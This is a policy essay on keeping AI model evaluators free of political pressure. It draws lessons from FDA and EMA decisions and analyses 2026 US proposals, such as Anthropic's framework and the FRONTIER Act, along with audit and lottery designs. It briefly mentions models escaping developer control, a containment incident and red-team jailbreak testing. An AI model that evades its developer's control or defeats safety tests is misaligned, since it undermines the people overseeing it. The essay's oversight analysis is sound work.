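In September 2025 Makary and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told Republican state attorneys general that the FDA was reviewing the safety of mifepristone, a drug used in most American abortions. They said the FDA had previously loosened restrictions on the drug without adequate study, and cited a conservative think tank's analysis that reported a much higher rate of serious complications than clinical trials had. Other researchers criticized the analysis for counting events that were not serious complications of the drug.

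Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that FDA Commissioner Marty Makary had asked staff to delay a safety review of the abortion pill mifepristone until after the midterm elections. The health department denied delaying the review for political reasons and said a careful review takes time. If the report is right, the delay would let the administration avoid a controversial decision before the vote, without favoring either side's view of the drug's safety.

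Abortion policy still affected the agency a year later. *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton* (Gardner, 2026) reports that Heidi Overton, the nominee for commissioner, lost crucial Senate support because of her views on vaccines, access to abortion drugs and flavored vapes. The White House withdrew her nomination in November 2026.

#### Priority vouchers

In 2025 Makary created a voucher that promised a drug a review in one or two months instead of the usual ten or more. A drug qualified by serving one of five national priorities (McGovern 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). The agency awarded 22 vouchers, none of them after Makary left in May 2026, but the health department says the pilot is continuing.

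One of the priorities was affordability, which linked the FDA's schedule to the White House's price negotiations. On 6 November 2025 the agency announced vouchers for obesity drugs from Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk, the same day Trump announced price agreements with both companies. A rival without a deal could reach the market months later, even though a company's willingness to make a deal with the president has no bearing on whether its drug is safe. The administration could defend the vouchers as an open policy of rewarding lower prices, and they did not change the legal test for approval.

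The selection process made favoritism hard to rule out. Experts repeatedly questioned how the FDA chose the winners, according to *FDA puts commissioner's priority voucher framework on ice* (Barrie, 2026). RAPS's *Industry groups press FDA for transparency, next steps for CNPV program* reports that drug companies' own associations asked for more openness. Peter Stein, a former head of the Office of New Drugs, objected to the speed and called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*.

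Makary's FDA was more open than its predecessors in one respect. In July 2025 it began publishing large numbers of its drug rejection letters, which it had previously kept confidential in most cases. Outsiders need these letters to compare refusals and spot an abnormal one. *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reports that publication seems to have stopped too.

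### Europe's separate opinion and decision

Hahn told the House committee that the country should seriously consider making the FDA independent of the health department, because he found it problematic that others could reverse scientific decisions. For drugs that the European Union authorizes centrally, a committee of the European Medicines Agency gives a scientific opinion, and the European Commission makes the legally binding decision.

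Each member state nominates a committee member, so no single government can choose a majority. Two members lead separate assessments, and a company that receives a negative opinion can ask for a re-examination led by different people. The agency publishes its assessment after the Commission's decision. If the Commission proposes to depart from the opinion, it must attach a detailed explanation, and national governments vote on the proposal.

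The European Commission almost always follows the advice of the European Medicines Agency's scientific committee, but it can delay a decision. In May 2024 it declined to adopt the committee's negative opinion on Translarna, a treatment for a fatal muscle disease, and asked the committee to review the evidence again. Patients and their families had campaigned to keep the drug. The committee advised against it again, and the Commission ended the drug's authorization in March 2025. Politicians may have had good reasons to want a second review, and the public could see that the scientists had not changed their conclusion.

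The split would have made Sebelius's intervention less unusual but just as visible, since she overruled a published scientific judgment in writing. It would have helped more in 2004, when the pressure reached the officials who were supposed to make the scientific judgment. Even then, separate institutions would not have been enough if the White House could have chosen the committee or threatened its members' jobs.

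### What carries over to AI

An AI evaluation body could copy the FDA's record-keeping with little effort. Testers could sign and date their conclusions before senior officials see a draft decision, and an official who disagreed would have to write a separate explanation. If the White House asked for a change, the original conclusion would still be on file. Classified tests could follow the same procedure, with the file read by inspectors who have security clearances.

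A written agreement before testing would also help. The FDA's rule allows for new science but requires the agency to identify what has changed. An AI evaluator could likewise explain why a newly discovered jailbreak justified an extra test. CAISI took a step toward this by committing in advance to its tests for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Drug regulators can choose what to measure more easily than AI evaluators can. Doctors broadly agree on what counts as a death or an infection, and a trial can count them in people who took the drug and people who did not. AI evaluators usually cannot wait for the harm they are worried about, such as a pathogen release, so they measure a substitute, like the share of hazardous questions a model answers. Substitutes can be contested even in medicine. In the aducanumab case, experts disagreed about using a reduction in amyloid as the measure, although researchers had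 studied the protein for decades. Fixing an AI threshold in advance can therefore stop officials from changing it to help a friend, but the threshold may still be a poor measure of danger.

A drug also contains the same molecule after its trial, and its manufacturer needs permission for important changes. But an AI developer can change a model's filters overnight, and users can give the model tools that the testers never tried. Anthropic trained a new safeguard for Fable 5 in less than three weeks while the government's restrictions were in force. A finding about an AI model would need to specify the version, safeguards and tools it covers, and evaluators would need a rule for which changes require a new test.

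This instability also makes it harder to show that a decision was abnormal. GAO could compare Plan B with 67 decisions made over eleven years under much the same legal standard. But tests that an AI evaluator used even a year earlier may be too easy for a new model, so an official accused of treating one company differently could plausibly answer that the technology had changed.

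## How tightly can the mandate and criteria be written?

The court in the Plan B case could fault the FDA partly because the law limited what the agency could consider. Lawmakers could limit an AI evaluation body in the same way, by listing the dangers it may judge and requiring it to set its tests and thresholds before it sees any results. Davis called this confining discretion, and several American proposals from 2026 attempt it.

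### Anthropic's June framework

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) recommended rules for the largest AI developers. The company published it in June, the same month the Commerce Department's directive took two of its models offline. Anthropic has an obvious interest in limiting the government's power to block models, though the rules it recommended would also apply to Anthropic itself.

The rules cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. They concern four risks: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that any power to block a model "must be scoped" to these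 four.

The framework offers a menu of enforcement options instead of a single design. In one of them, an agency reviews the reports that developers and independent evaluators must produce, and looks for four violations:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was not "sufficiently disinterested or qualified".
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
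- The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that a model, even with its safeguards on, poses a "significant risk" of catastrophe in one of the four areas.

The agency could respond to a violation with fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects it or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. An optional safeguard called "cabined discretion" would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk. An official who thought a model was dangerous would need to identify a listed violation before acting.

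These rules leave less discretion than a "public interest" standard, but they do not remove it. An official who could not call a model dangerous could still call the evaluator who cleared it unqualified. Anthropic suggests licenses, published standards or ratings for evaluators, any of which would narrow that judgment, but it also allows the agency to review qualifications case by case. "Significant risk" is also vague. The framework borrows California's definition of a catastrophe, which starts at about 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but it does not specify how likely the catastrophe must be. One evaluator might object at a 1 in 100 chance and another at 1 in 10,000.

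Penalizing the first violation carries the danger seen in Klubrádió's case, because a hostile official could delay a company's next model over a missing document. But the penalty is milder than Hungary's, since it ends when the developer supplies the document.

### How later proposals changed the scope

On 23 July a bipartisan group led by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines catastrophic risk by its cause and size. The harm must reach more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped with a weapon, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage, so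 an official could not use a model's comment that upset investors as evidence of catastrophic risk.

Elsewhere the bill is much looser. Licensed evaluators must judge whether a developer has reduced a model's risks enough for its "anticipated benefits" to outweigh them. The bill doesn't specify which benefits count. An evaluator who thought a model was politically slanted could put a low value on its benefits and fail it without mentioning politics.

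In October Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft AI bill (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, 2026). The bill's leak put the company on the defensive (Gold, *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, 2026). Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*, 2026). The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). TechCrunch remarked that such catastrophes were somewhat removed from the incidents that had recently worried the industry, in which AI agents hacked or probed websites.

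Amodei's next proposal, an "early outline" of legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), was broader. It would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and "other key national security risks", as quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Under the proposal, the government could block internal training and use as well as public releases if they presented "an unacceptable risk to the public".

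| Proposal | Dangers covered | When the government could block a model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework (June) | Biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, automated research | After a listed violation |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Several kinds of weapon, loss of control, unsupervised cyberattacks and some crimes | On a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft bill (October) | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | If it poses an imminent risk above a fixed level of harm |
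| Amodei's essay (November) | Biology, cybersecurity, loss of control, "other key national security risks" | If it poses an "unacceptable risk to the public" |

The phrase "other key national security risks" makes an otherwise closed list open-ended. The Commerce Department's June directive also cited national security, so the November wording would have done little to prevent it. Amodei asked for a "well-defined administrative process" to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", but a process cannot keep officials within a mandate whose limits are unclear.

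One argument for including training is that an unreleased model can be stolen or cause damage inside the company that built it. The FRONTIER Act would also cover development and internal use. But nobody outside the company can test a model that the government has stopped in training, so a pretext would be even harder to expose.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the November proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Karpf (2026) had already objected to an earlier Amodei essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that Anthropic is winning the race it wants the government to regulate. This objection is a reason to check whose rivals each rule would burden, but whether a closed list would restrain officials depends on its wording, not on who wrote it.

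### The objection that conditions drift

Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that a narrow mandate will not stay narrow. In May 2026, when the White House was considering a review of models before their release, Loesel (2026) replied in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* that any such review gives an administration leverage, because a company then needs only the government's approval to start earning revenue. The first condition for approval might be safeguards against building cyberweapons. A later administration could ask for proof that the model avoids outputs it considers harmful, or tell the developer to "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy on X".

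Loesel cites China as a precedent. In 2022 it began requiring platforms to register their algorithms. Regulators later withheld approval until a model satisfied them politically, so registration became a license in practice. This is good evidence that a registry can become a licensing system, but weaker evidence that a list of physical dangers will grow to include opinions, because China's rules for generative AI covered political content from the start. GSA's purchasing clause, which addresses safety and ideology together, is closer to what Loesel fears.

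Loesel would keep testing voluntary and leave it to CAISI. But officials restricted Anthropic's models by directive and, the following month, OpenAI's by request, both without a licensing law, which weakens the case for that alternative. An administration can use an old, vague law as leverage, so declining to write a new one does not prevent drift.

### Four ways to limit drift

If the law sets a closed list of dangers, an official who wants to punish an opinion has to describe it as one of them. That is sometimes easy. The FRONTIER Act's definition includes a model "evading control" of its developer or a user, and an official could try to apply that to a model that refused a government agency's request. The required level of harm is therefore as important as the list, because a refusal to write a speech, for example, would not meet a threshold such as 50 deaths.

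A closed list for one agency also does little if another agency can act under a different law. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model "on imminent-catastrophic-risk grounds". An official might argue that an export control aimed at foreign spies rests on other grounds. Anthropic's October draft is stricter because it bars every other department, agency or officer from suspending a model's development, release or internal use.

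A simple ban on viewpoint findings would probably work no better than section 326 of the Communications Act, which prohibits censorship but which broadcast officials have avoided by giving other reasons. The ban would be stronger if it also required evaluators to ask whether they would reach the same finding with the politics reversed, because a reviewer could repeat that test.

**Expiry dates.** A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the commerce secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. Lawmakers could also set an expiry date for the power itself. An earlier draft from Trahan and Obernolte put a three-year limit on its override of state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Expiry dates make officials justify a restriction again, but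 renewals can become routine, and a useful power can lapse because Congress is too busy to renew it.

Testing deadlines have a similar weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that, under another federal framework, developers could release a model if CAISI did not finish evaluating it in time. This would protect a company from endless delay, but an administration could clear a friend's dangerous model by understaffing CAISI.

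**The legislature could vote on each new risk.** The agency would only propose additions to the list. The U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a Senate bill, took this approach to the definition of a covered model. The commerce secretary would have recommended changes to Congress at least every two years.

Requiring a legislative vote causes delay. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Amodei complained in June that AI could be transformed in the years Congress takes to act. A vote also wouldn't stop a legislature that wants to punish opinions, though its members would have to do so in public.

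### A model clause

The clause below combines these ideas with rules on testing. Its harm levels come from the FRONTIER Act, and its list of dangers comes from Anthropic's October draft.

> 1. The agency may restrict the release or use of a model only if the model materially raises the chance that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The agency must compare the model with sources of help other than AI models, and must assume that users will remove any safeguard they can.
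> 2. The agency may not base a finding on an opinion that a model expresses. A finding breaks this rule if it would be different for an output that took the opposite political side but had the same accuracy and potential harm.
> 3. Before testing, the agency must record its method and threshold. It must apply them to every model with equivalent capabilities in the area under test. If it departs from them, it must give written scientific reasons and report the results under both methods.
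> 4. The agency may test for a danger outside paragraph 1 for up to 180 days after publishing its reasons. It may restrict a model on that ground only after the legislature adds the danger to paragraph 1.
> 5. No other agency may restrict a model because of its capabilities. Each restriction expires after 90 days unless the agency makes a new finding, and this law expires after five years.

The comparison with sources other than AI models follows the FRONTIER Act, which excludes information that people can already get "from a source other than a foundation model". If the agency had to compare each model with existing ones, a series of models, each slightly more dangerous than the last, could all pass. The drawback is that a developer in Anthropic's position could not defend itself under paragraph 1 by showing that rival models find the same software flaws. It would have to argue under paragraph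 3 that the agency should treat those rivals the same way.

#### Three invented findings

**Help with a biological weapon.** Testers give 60 biology students a simulated planning task. The 30 who use the model complete 45 percent of the steps, and the 30 who use only textbooks and search engines complete 20 percent. The difference of 25 percentage points exceeds the danger threshold of 15 that the agency had recorded. This finding fits the clause, and the students' politics are irrelevant to it. Somebody still has to judge whether better planning in a simulation makes a real attack with more than 50 casualties more likely. Under paragraph 1, the agency "may" restrict the model, so a friendly official could ignore the result. To prevent this, the clause should also require written reasons whenever a model crosses the threshold and the agency does nothing.

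A user asks a model whether the president's pardon of a donor was corrupt, and it answers yes. The developer had instructed the model to stay neutral, so an official reports that it has escaped its developer's control. That finding fails under paragraph 1 because the answer could not cause harm on the required scale. It also fails under paragraph 2 if the official would have ignored an answer that defended the pardon. But the official could drop the complaint and order an early hacking test of the same model. Paragraph 3 makes that more expensive because the agency would also have to test equivalent models from other companies.

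**Automated election deception.** Suppose testers find that a model can run thousands of accounts that send voters a false polling date, and that this works equally well against supporters of every party. The finding favours no party and the danger is serious, but the clause does not let the agency block the model, because a lost vote is neither an injury nor property damage. The agency could test for the danger under paragraph 4, publish its findings and ask the legislature to act. The legislature could safely add "false statements about when, where or how to vote" to the clause, because anyone can check such statements, but adding "election misinformation" would let officials rule on disputed political claims. If the election were a month away, the legislature would probably act too late, and the government would have to rely on laws against the people who deceive voters.

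### Fixing the test in advance

A test plan should specify the model version, the types of task, how much effort testers will put into elicitation, the grading rule, the threshold and how sampling error will be handled. If the evaluation body in the earlier example of 200 hazardous requests had signed such a plan, its officials could not have lowered the limit from 10 percent to 7 after seeing the scores.

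The FRONTIER Act would require private evaluators applying for a license to submit a plan that sets out their benchmarks, metrics and methods. The government would have to revoke the license if the evaluator departed from the plan in a way that "materially impairs" its work, or if new technology made its methods obsolete. Revoking a license for obsolete methods is sensible, but officials could also use this ground as a pretext for removing an evaluator whose findings displease them.

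Fixing a threshold early is less useful when officials can guess the results. If one company's last model complied with 12 percent of hazardous requests and its rival's with 6 percent, an official could set the next limit at 10 percent and have a good idea which company would fail. The plan should therefore explain why a model that exceeds 10 percent is meaningfully more dangerous.

The same problem affects the size limits that decide which developers the law covers. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs, so a small change in a limit could include or exempt a particular company. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its limits on computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them, so they could not extend the law to a small company they disliked, though they could still exempt one they favored. Such an exemption would be slow and visible, because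 a change takes effect at least 180 days after publication, and officials must publish the basis for their decision each time they review the limits.

#### Equal treatment

Anthropic proposes that an agency hold all models "of equivalent capabilities" to the same standards, and that no developer gain or lose for reasons unrelated to a model's evaluation record or its dangerous capabilities. Two equally capable models could still get different results if only one had good safeguards.

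The hard part of an equal-treatment rule is deciding which models are equivalent. Under such a rule, the Commerce Department would have had to explain in June why it restricted Fable 5 and not GPT-5.5. It could have answered that the models were not equivalent, even if both could produce the same exploit. A fair comparison would use scores in the area that caused the concern instead of overall ability. It also requires scores for both models, so an agency could avoid the rule by testing only one company's models. Requiring the agency to test a model's equivalents within, say, 60 days of testing that model would close this gap, but it would take more staff than CAISI has had.

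#### Reasons for a departure

Evaluators will sometimes have good reasons to change a plan, such as a new jailbreak or a broken test. The FRONTIER Act gives developers 30 days to publish a justification when they significantly change their safety frameworks. An evaluation body could accept the same duty. Reporting the result under both the old and new methods, as the model clause requires, would show whether the change decided the outcome.

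### What tight rules cost

Lawmakers cannot list a danger they have not thought of. The FRONTIER Act was about a month old when one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, sought to add rules on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Anthropic also expects its four risks to need adjusting. In September, Senate negotiators considered a more flexible approach that combined a general "duty of care" for AI companies with a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Such a duty could cover a new danger as soon as it appeared, but officials would have far more room to decide what the duty meant. For most risks, a better compromise seems to be letting an agency test for new dangers immediately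 but not block models because of them. This would fail if a new danger were both catastrophic and sudden.

Tests can also become outdated while the list of dangers stays the same. A plan can allow for this by specifying how testers search for failures instead of which questions they ask. For example, it could give testers 100 hours and an agreed set of tools to break each model's safeguards. They could then use attacks discovered after the plan was signed.

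An evaluation body can keep its test items secret, so that developers cannot train for them, and still prove that it did not change them. Before testing, it would run the file of questions and grading rules through a standard program that produces a short code, called a hash, and publish the hash. Changing even one word of the file would produce a different hash, so an inspector could later confirm that the testers had used the original file. The body would have to register only one file for each test. Otherwise it could publish hashes for several files and reveal only the file that gave the result it wanted.

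The same method would suit classified hacking tests such as those under Executive Order 14409, but it cannot show that a secret threshold was reasonable. A government could publish the list of dangers, the level of harm that counts, the rule on equal treatment and the name of the official who signs the finding, because attackers would learn much less from these than they might from the exact threshold. A secret threshold can constrain officials only if someone who has a security clearance and does not answer to them holds a copy from before the test.

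## Who should hold the judgment?

Even under a tightly written law, someone has to run the tests and sign the findings. Whoever appoints, pays or can dismiss that person can influence the result. The table compares five arrangements as they would work in the United States. They can overlap, since a voluntary scheme can use any kind of tester.

| Arrangement | Who appoints the evaluators | Who pays | Who can dismiss them | Easiest route for pressure |
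|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive agency, such as CAISSI (formerly CAISI) | The Commerce Department | Congress | The department and the president | A call from the White House |
| Multi-member commission | The president, usually with the Senate's consent | Congress, sometimes with industry fees | The president | A threat of removal |
| Licensed private evaluators | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | The developer can hire another; the government can revoke the license | The next contract, or the license |
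| Federally funded research center | The nonprofit or university that runs it | The sponsoring agency | Its managers; the sponsor can end the agreement | The sponsor's budget |
| Voluntary testing | The tester's own managers, with the developer's consent | The government, a donor or the developer | The developer can withdraw access | Access to models, or an informal government request |

### An executive agency

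An agency such as the Commerce Department's testing center can read classified evidence and act quickly. It is also the easiest body for a president to control, and the center's staff have reportedly been asked to report informally to a White House office.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would give the center a basis in law. It would authorize $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times the center's regular budget, and let the center charge fees to large developers and licensed evaluators, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. With more money, the center could test more models and would have less excuse for testing selectively. But the commerce secretary would still appoint the director, and the fees would make the center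 partly dependent on companies it tests.

A democratic defense of presidential control is that voters know whom to blame for a bad decision. This defense works for a signed order but poorly for a private request to soften a report, because voters never hear about the request.

### A commission after *Trump v. Slaughter*

For most of the past century, Congress used commissions to keep regulators at some distance from the president. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has five seats with staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three members may come from one party. By law the president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

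In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, six U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners at will because the agency exercises executive power. They overruled what was left of a 1935 precedent that had protected commissioners. Chief Justice John Roberts cited the FTC's power to write rules with the force of law, investigate companies and judge cases against them, and sue in federal court. An AI commission that could set binding rules for tests, fine developers or suspend models would do similar work, so the president could dismiss its members over a finding.

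Congress can still give a commission several members, fixed terms and public votes. These features have some value, because a commissioner who dissents in public gives outsiders an informed account of what went wrong, as Anna Gomez has done at the FCC. But the president can now dismiss that commissioner and leave the seat empty. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) predicts that agency policy will change more from one administration to the next. AI developers could then face a new threshold under each new president.

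The ruling leaves more room for a body that only investigates and reports. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions, and that an agency with no executive power need not come under the president's control. The leaders of a commission that tested models and reported to Congress, but had no power to give orders, might therefore keep their protection from dismissal, so that a president could not fire them to bury a report. GAO already audits agencies for Congress. The commission would, however, need developers' cooperation, or Congress's help, to get access to the models.

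The justices also left the Federal Reserve, the central bank, out of their ruling because of its distinct history. On the same day, they voted 5 to 4 to let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss, keep her post during her lawsuit, as Bomboy (2026) describes in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. An AI commission could not easily claim the same exception, since it would have no comparable history.

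Roberts also argued that protecting an agency from the president often makes it more subservient to Congress. The AD-X2 dispute supports his argument, because some of the pressure on the Bureau of Standards came from Congress. But pressure from Congress is often easier to see. In the Plan B case, senators openly blocked nominees, while evidence of White House involvement came out only in sworn testimony.

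#### Job protection for technical staff

Career scientists have traditionally had more protection from dismissal than the people who run their agencies. This protection is fairer to the scientists, and it also helps preserve evidence of internal disagreement. FDA reviewers wrote down their disagreement over Plan B and later testified about it, and staff who can easily lose their jobs are less likely to do either.

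That protection has become weaker. In January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to move career posts that influence policy into Schedule Policy/Career, which makes dismissal easier. An administration could argue that people who judge AI models influence policy. *Slaughter* may weaken the protection further. According to the ABA Journal, Columbia law professor Gillian Metzger noted that the majority described the president's power to remove "subordinates" very broadly and made no exception for civil service protections. Other precedents still protect federal workers, so the effect on testers is uncertain.

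The Great American AI Act would let the center pay technical experts more than the usual federal pay scale allows. It would also protect employees of AI companies who report violations of federal AI law. The summary of the draft describes no new protection for government scientists whose superiors ask them to change a finding.

### Licensed private evaluators

Under both the Great American AI Act and its successor, the FRONTIER Act, private companies or nonprofits would do most of the assessment. Fathom, which promotes independent verification organizations (IVOs), says in Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that the idea is a decade old. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that technology moves too fast for fixed rules and that competing verifiers would keep improving their methods (Fathom). The sponsors similarly call IVOs "inherently more agile than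 a federal regulator" in a Q&A from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

Under the Great American draft, the Commerce Department's testing center would license the IVOs, and every developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire one. The FRONTIER Act moves the licensing to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. It limits the IVO requirement to developers that, over three years, take in more than $5 billion and spend at least $10 billion on AI. Developers in a lower tier need only an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety framework.

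The version before the U.S. House of Representatives describes an IVO's work in some detail:

1. The developer hires a licensed IVO and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems.
2. At least every six months, the IVO reports on whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough. It sends the report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time.
3. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the IVO has another seven to say whether the plan is adequate.
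4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a redacted copy.
5. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

Sending the report to both parties at once is a useful safeguard because neither can quietly obtain changes to the final version before the other sees it. But the secretary, not an IVO, decides whether to block a model, and can act even if the under secretary disagrees. The secretary also appoints the under secretary, and the bill puts no limit on dismissal. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, sees an advantage in this division because private specialists do the routine work and the Commerce Department steps in only when the risk is imminent.

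Neither proposal is law. The Great American AI Act never got beyond a discussion draft, and its override of state AI laws met early resistance. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called the override a "non-starter", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The FRONTIER Act, now H.R. 9925, went to two House committees and was pending in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI endorsed parts of the bill that month, including the audits. The bill will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

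#### Pressure from the developer

A developer that chooses and pays its evaluator can reward a lenient one by hiring it again. The FRONTIER Act's rules for annual audits ban payments that depend on the result and any financial interest between auditor and developer. The Act mostly leaves such rules for IVOs to the under secretary. Under either approach, an evaluator can still hope to be rehired.

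The bill gives IVOs a reason to be strict. An IVO must lose its license if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to act. But people harmed by a model could sue the IVO that assessed it only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, and would have to prove their case by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO's main incentive to be strict would therefore be keeping its license, which the government would control.

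#### Withdrawing a license

The bill requires an applicant to show that it is independent of the AI industry, but not of the administration. GAO would have to report every year on the market for IVOs, but its review of their independence would also cover only industry.

Two grounds for revocation depend heavily on judgment: that an IVO's methods are obsolete, and that a model it verified lacks enough protections for its benefits to outweigh its risks. An official could use either ground against an IVO that reported an imminent risk in a model from a company close to the president, or threaten to use it unless an IVO failed a disfavored company's model. As the broadcast cases show, a threat to a license can change behavior long before anyone revokes it.

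The bill provides for expert panels to advise on granting and revoking licenses. A panel's written objection would help expose a pretext, but the under secretary would write the rules for forming panels and could ignore their advice. The under secretary could also order a new assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" an earlier one, and so could keep ordering assessments until an IVO reached a different conclusion.

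The United States has not yet licensed any IVOs, so there is no record of abuse. A close parallel is college accreditation, in which private bodies judge colleges and the government decides whose judgment counts for federal student aid. Trump's April 2025 order, *Reforming Accreditation to Strengthen Higher Education*, directed the education secretary to penalize accreditors that required unlawful discrimination in the name of diversity programs, including by ending their federal recognition. The administration presented this as enforcement of civil rights law, and critics saw it as an attack on a political viewpoint. Either way, the government used its power over private evaluators to influence the standards they applied.

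### Federally funded research centers

Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research and development centers as outside assessors under Executive Order 14409. A nonprofit or university runs each center under a long-term agreement with a government agency. Liu's candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centers run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. Federal agencies with security clearances would still make the final decision.

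These centers have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Because their agreements restrict outside work, they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Their scientists are not federal employees, so a president cannot dismiss them directly. Liu accepts that an extra assessor would add time and cost, but considers this manageable because the centers already work for the Pentagon.

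That relationship is also the proposal's weakness. A center funded by the Pentagon has reason to please it, and the Pentagon has been in a dispute with Anthropic. The NSA sponsors one of Liu's candidates, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, so that center would be checking the agency that funds it. A center with a different sponsor, such as the Energy Department, would be a better check on the NSA, though a president could still pressure both that department and the Pentagon.

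### Dividing up the choices

No arrangement removes every way to apply pressure, but a government can divide the decisions among different people. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, help fund them and assign them to developers. They cite *Slaughter* as one reason Congress is less able to rely on independent agencies to do the testing.

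The clearinghouse would act as a neutral intermediary and assign auditors by public lottery, which would be the simplest way to keep both developers and officials from choosing the auditor. Suppose six auditors qualify and two of them would give in to political pressure. A single draw has a 1 in 3 chance of picking one of those two. If the clearinghouse drew two auditors and required both to agree on an adverse finding, the chance that pressure alone would produce such a finding falls to 1 in 15.

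The same rule would make it easier to clear a dangerous model, because one compliant auditor would be enough to prevent an adverse finding, and the chance of drawing at least one is 60 percent. Publishing both reports when the auditors disagree would help against either abuse. A lottery does little good if only two auditors have the necessary skills, or if an official can remove names from the list before the draw.

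**Pooled funding.** Developers would pay fees into a common fund, so an auditor's income would not depend on pleasing a particular client. The fees in the clearinghouse proposal are "opt-in", so developers who expect strict audits can stay out. Mandatory fees would prevent this. The fund should pay auditors by a published formula, or an official could punish an auditor by delaying its payments.

An IVO would have less to fear from one hostile official if several authorities could issue licenses, so that it could turn to another agency or a state. Fathom notes that states from California to Connecticut are considering bills, studies or pilots for IVOs. The FRONTIER Act instead creates a single federal licensor and bars states from imposing their own verification duties on developers. A good argument for a single licensor is that evaluators could otherwise seek a license wherever the standards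 were lowest. To prevent this, Congress could set a minimum standard and let more than one body apply it.

The NSA director now both sets the standard and applies it. Liu's proposal would separate these roles by putting an outside assessor between developers and the director. A president who wanted a particular result would then have to influence two institutions, and any disagreement between them would leave a record. However, each institution could blame the other for a mistake. To prevent this, the law could name one official to sign the decision and require that official to attach the assessor's report.

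The government would still oversee the clearinghouse. If it had the power to accredit and discipline auditors, the president could probably dismiss its leaders under *Slaughter*. Random assignment would help even then, because a new director who interfered with a public lottery would be easier to catch than one who chose auditors in private.

### Voluntary testing and the case against a power to block

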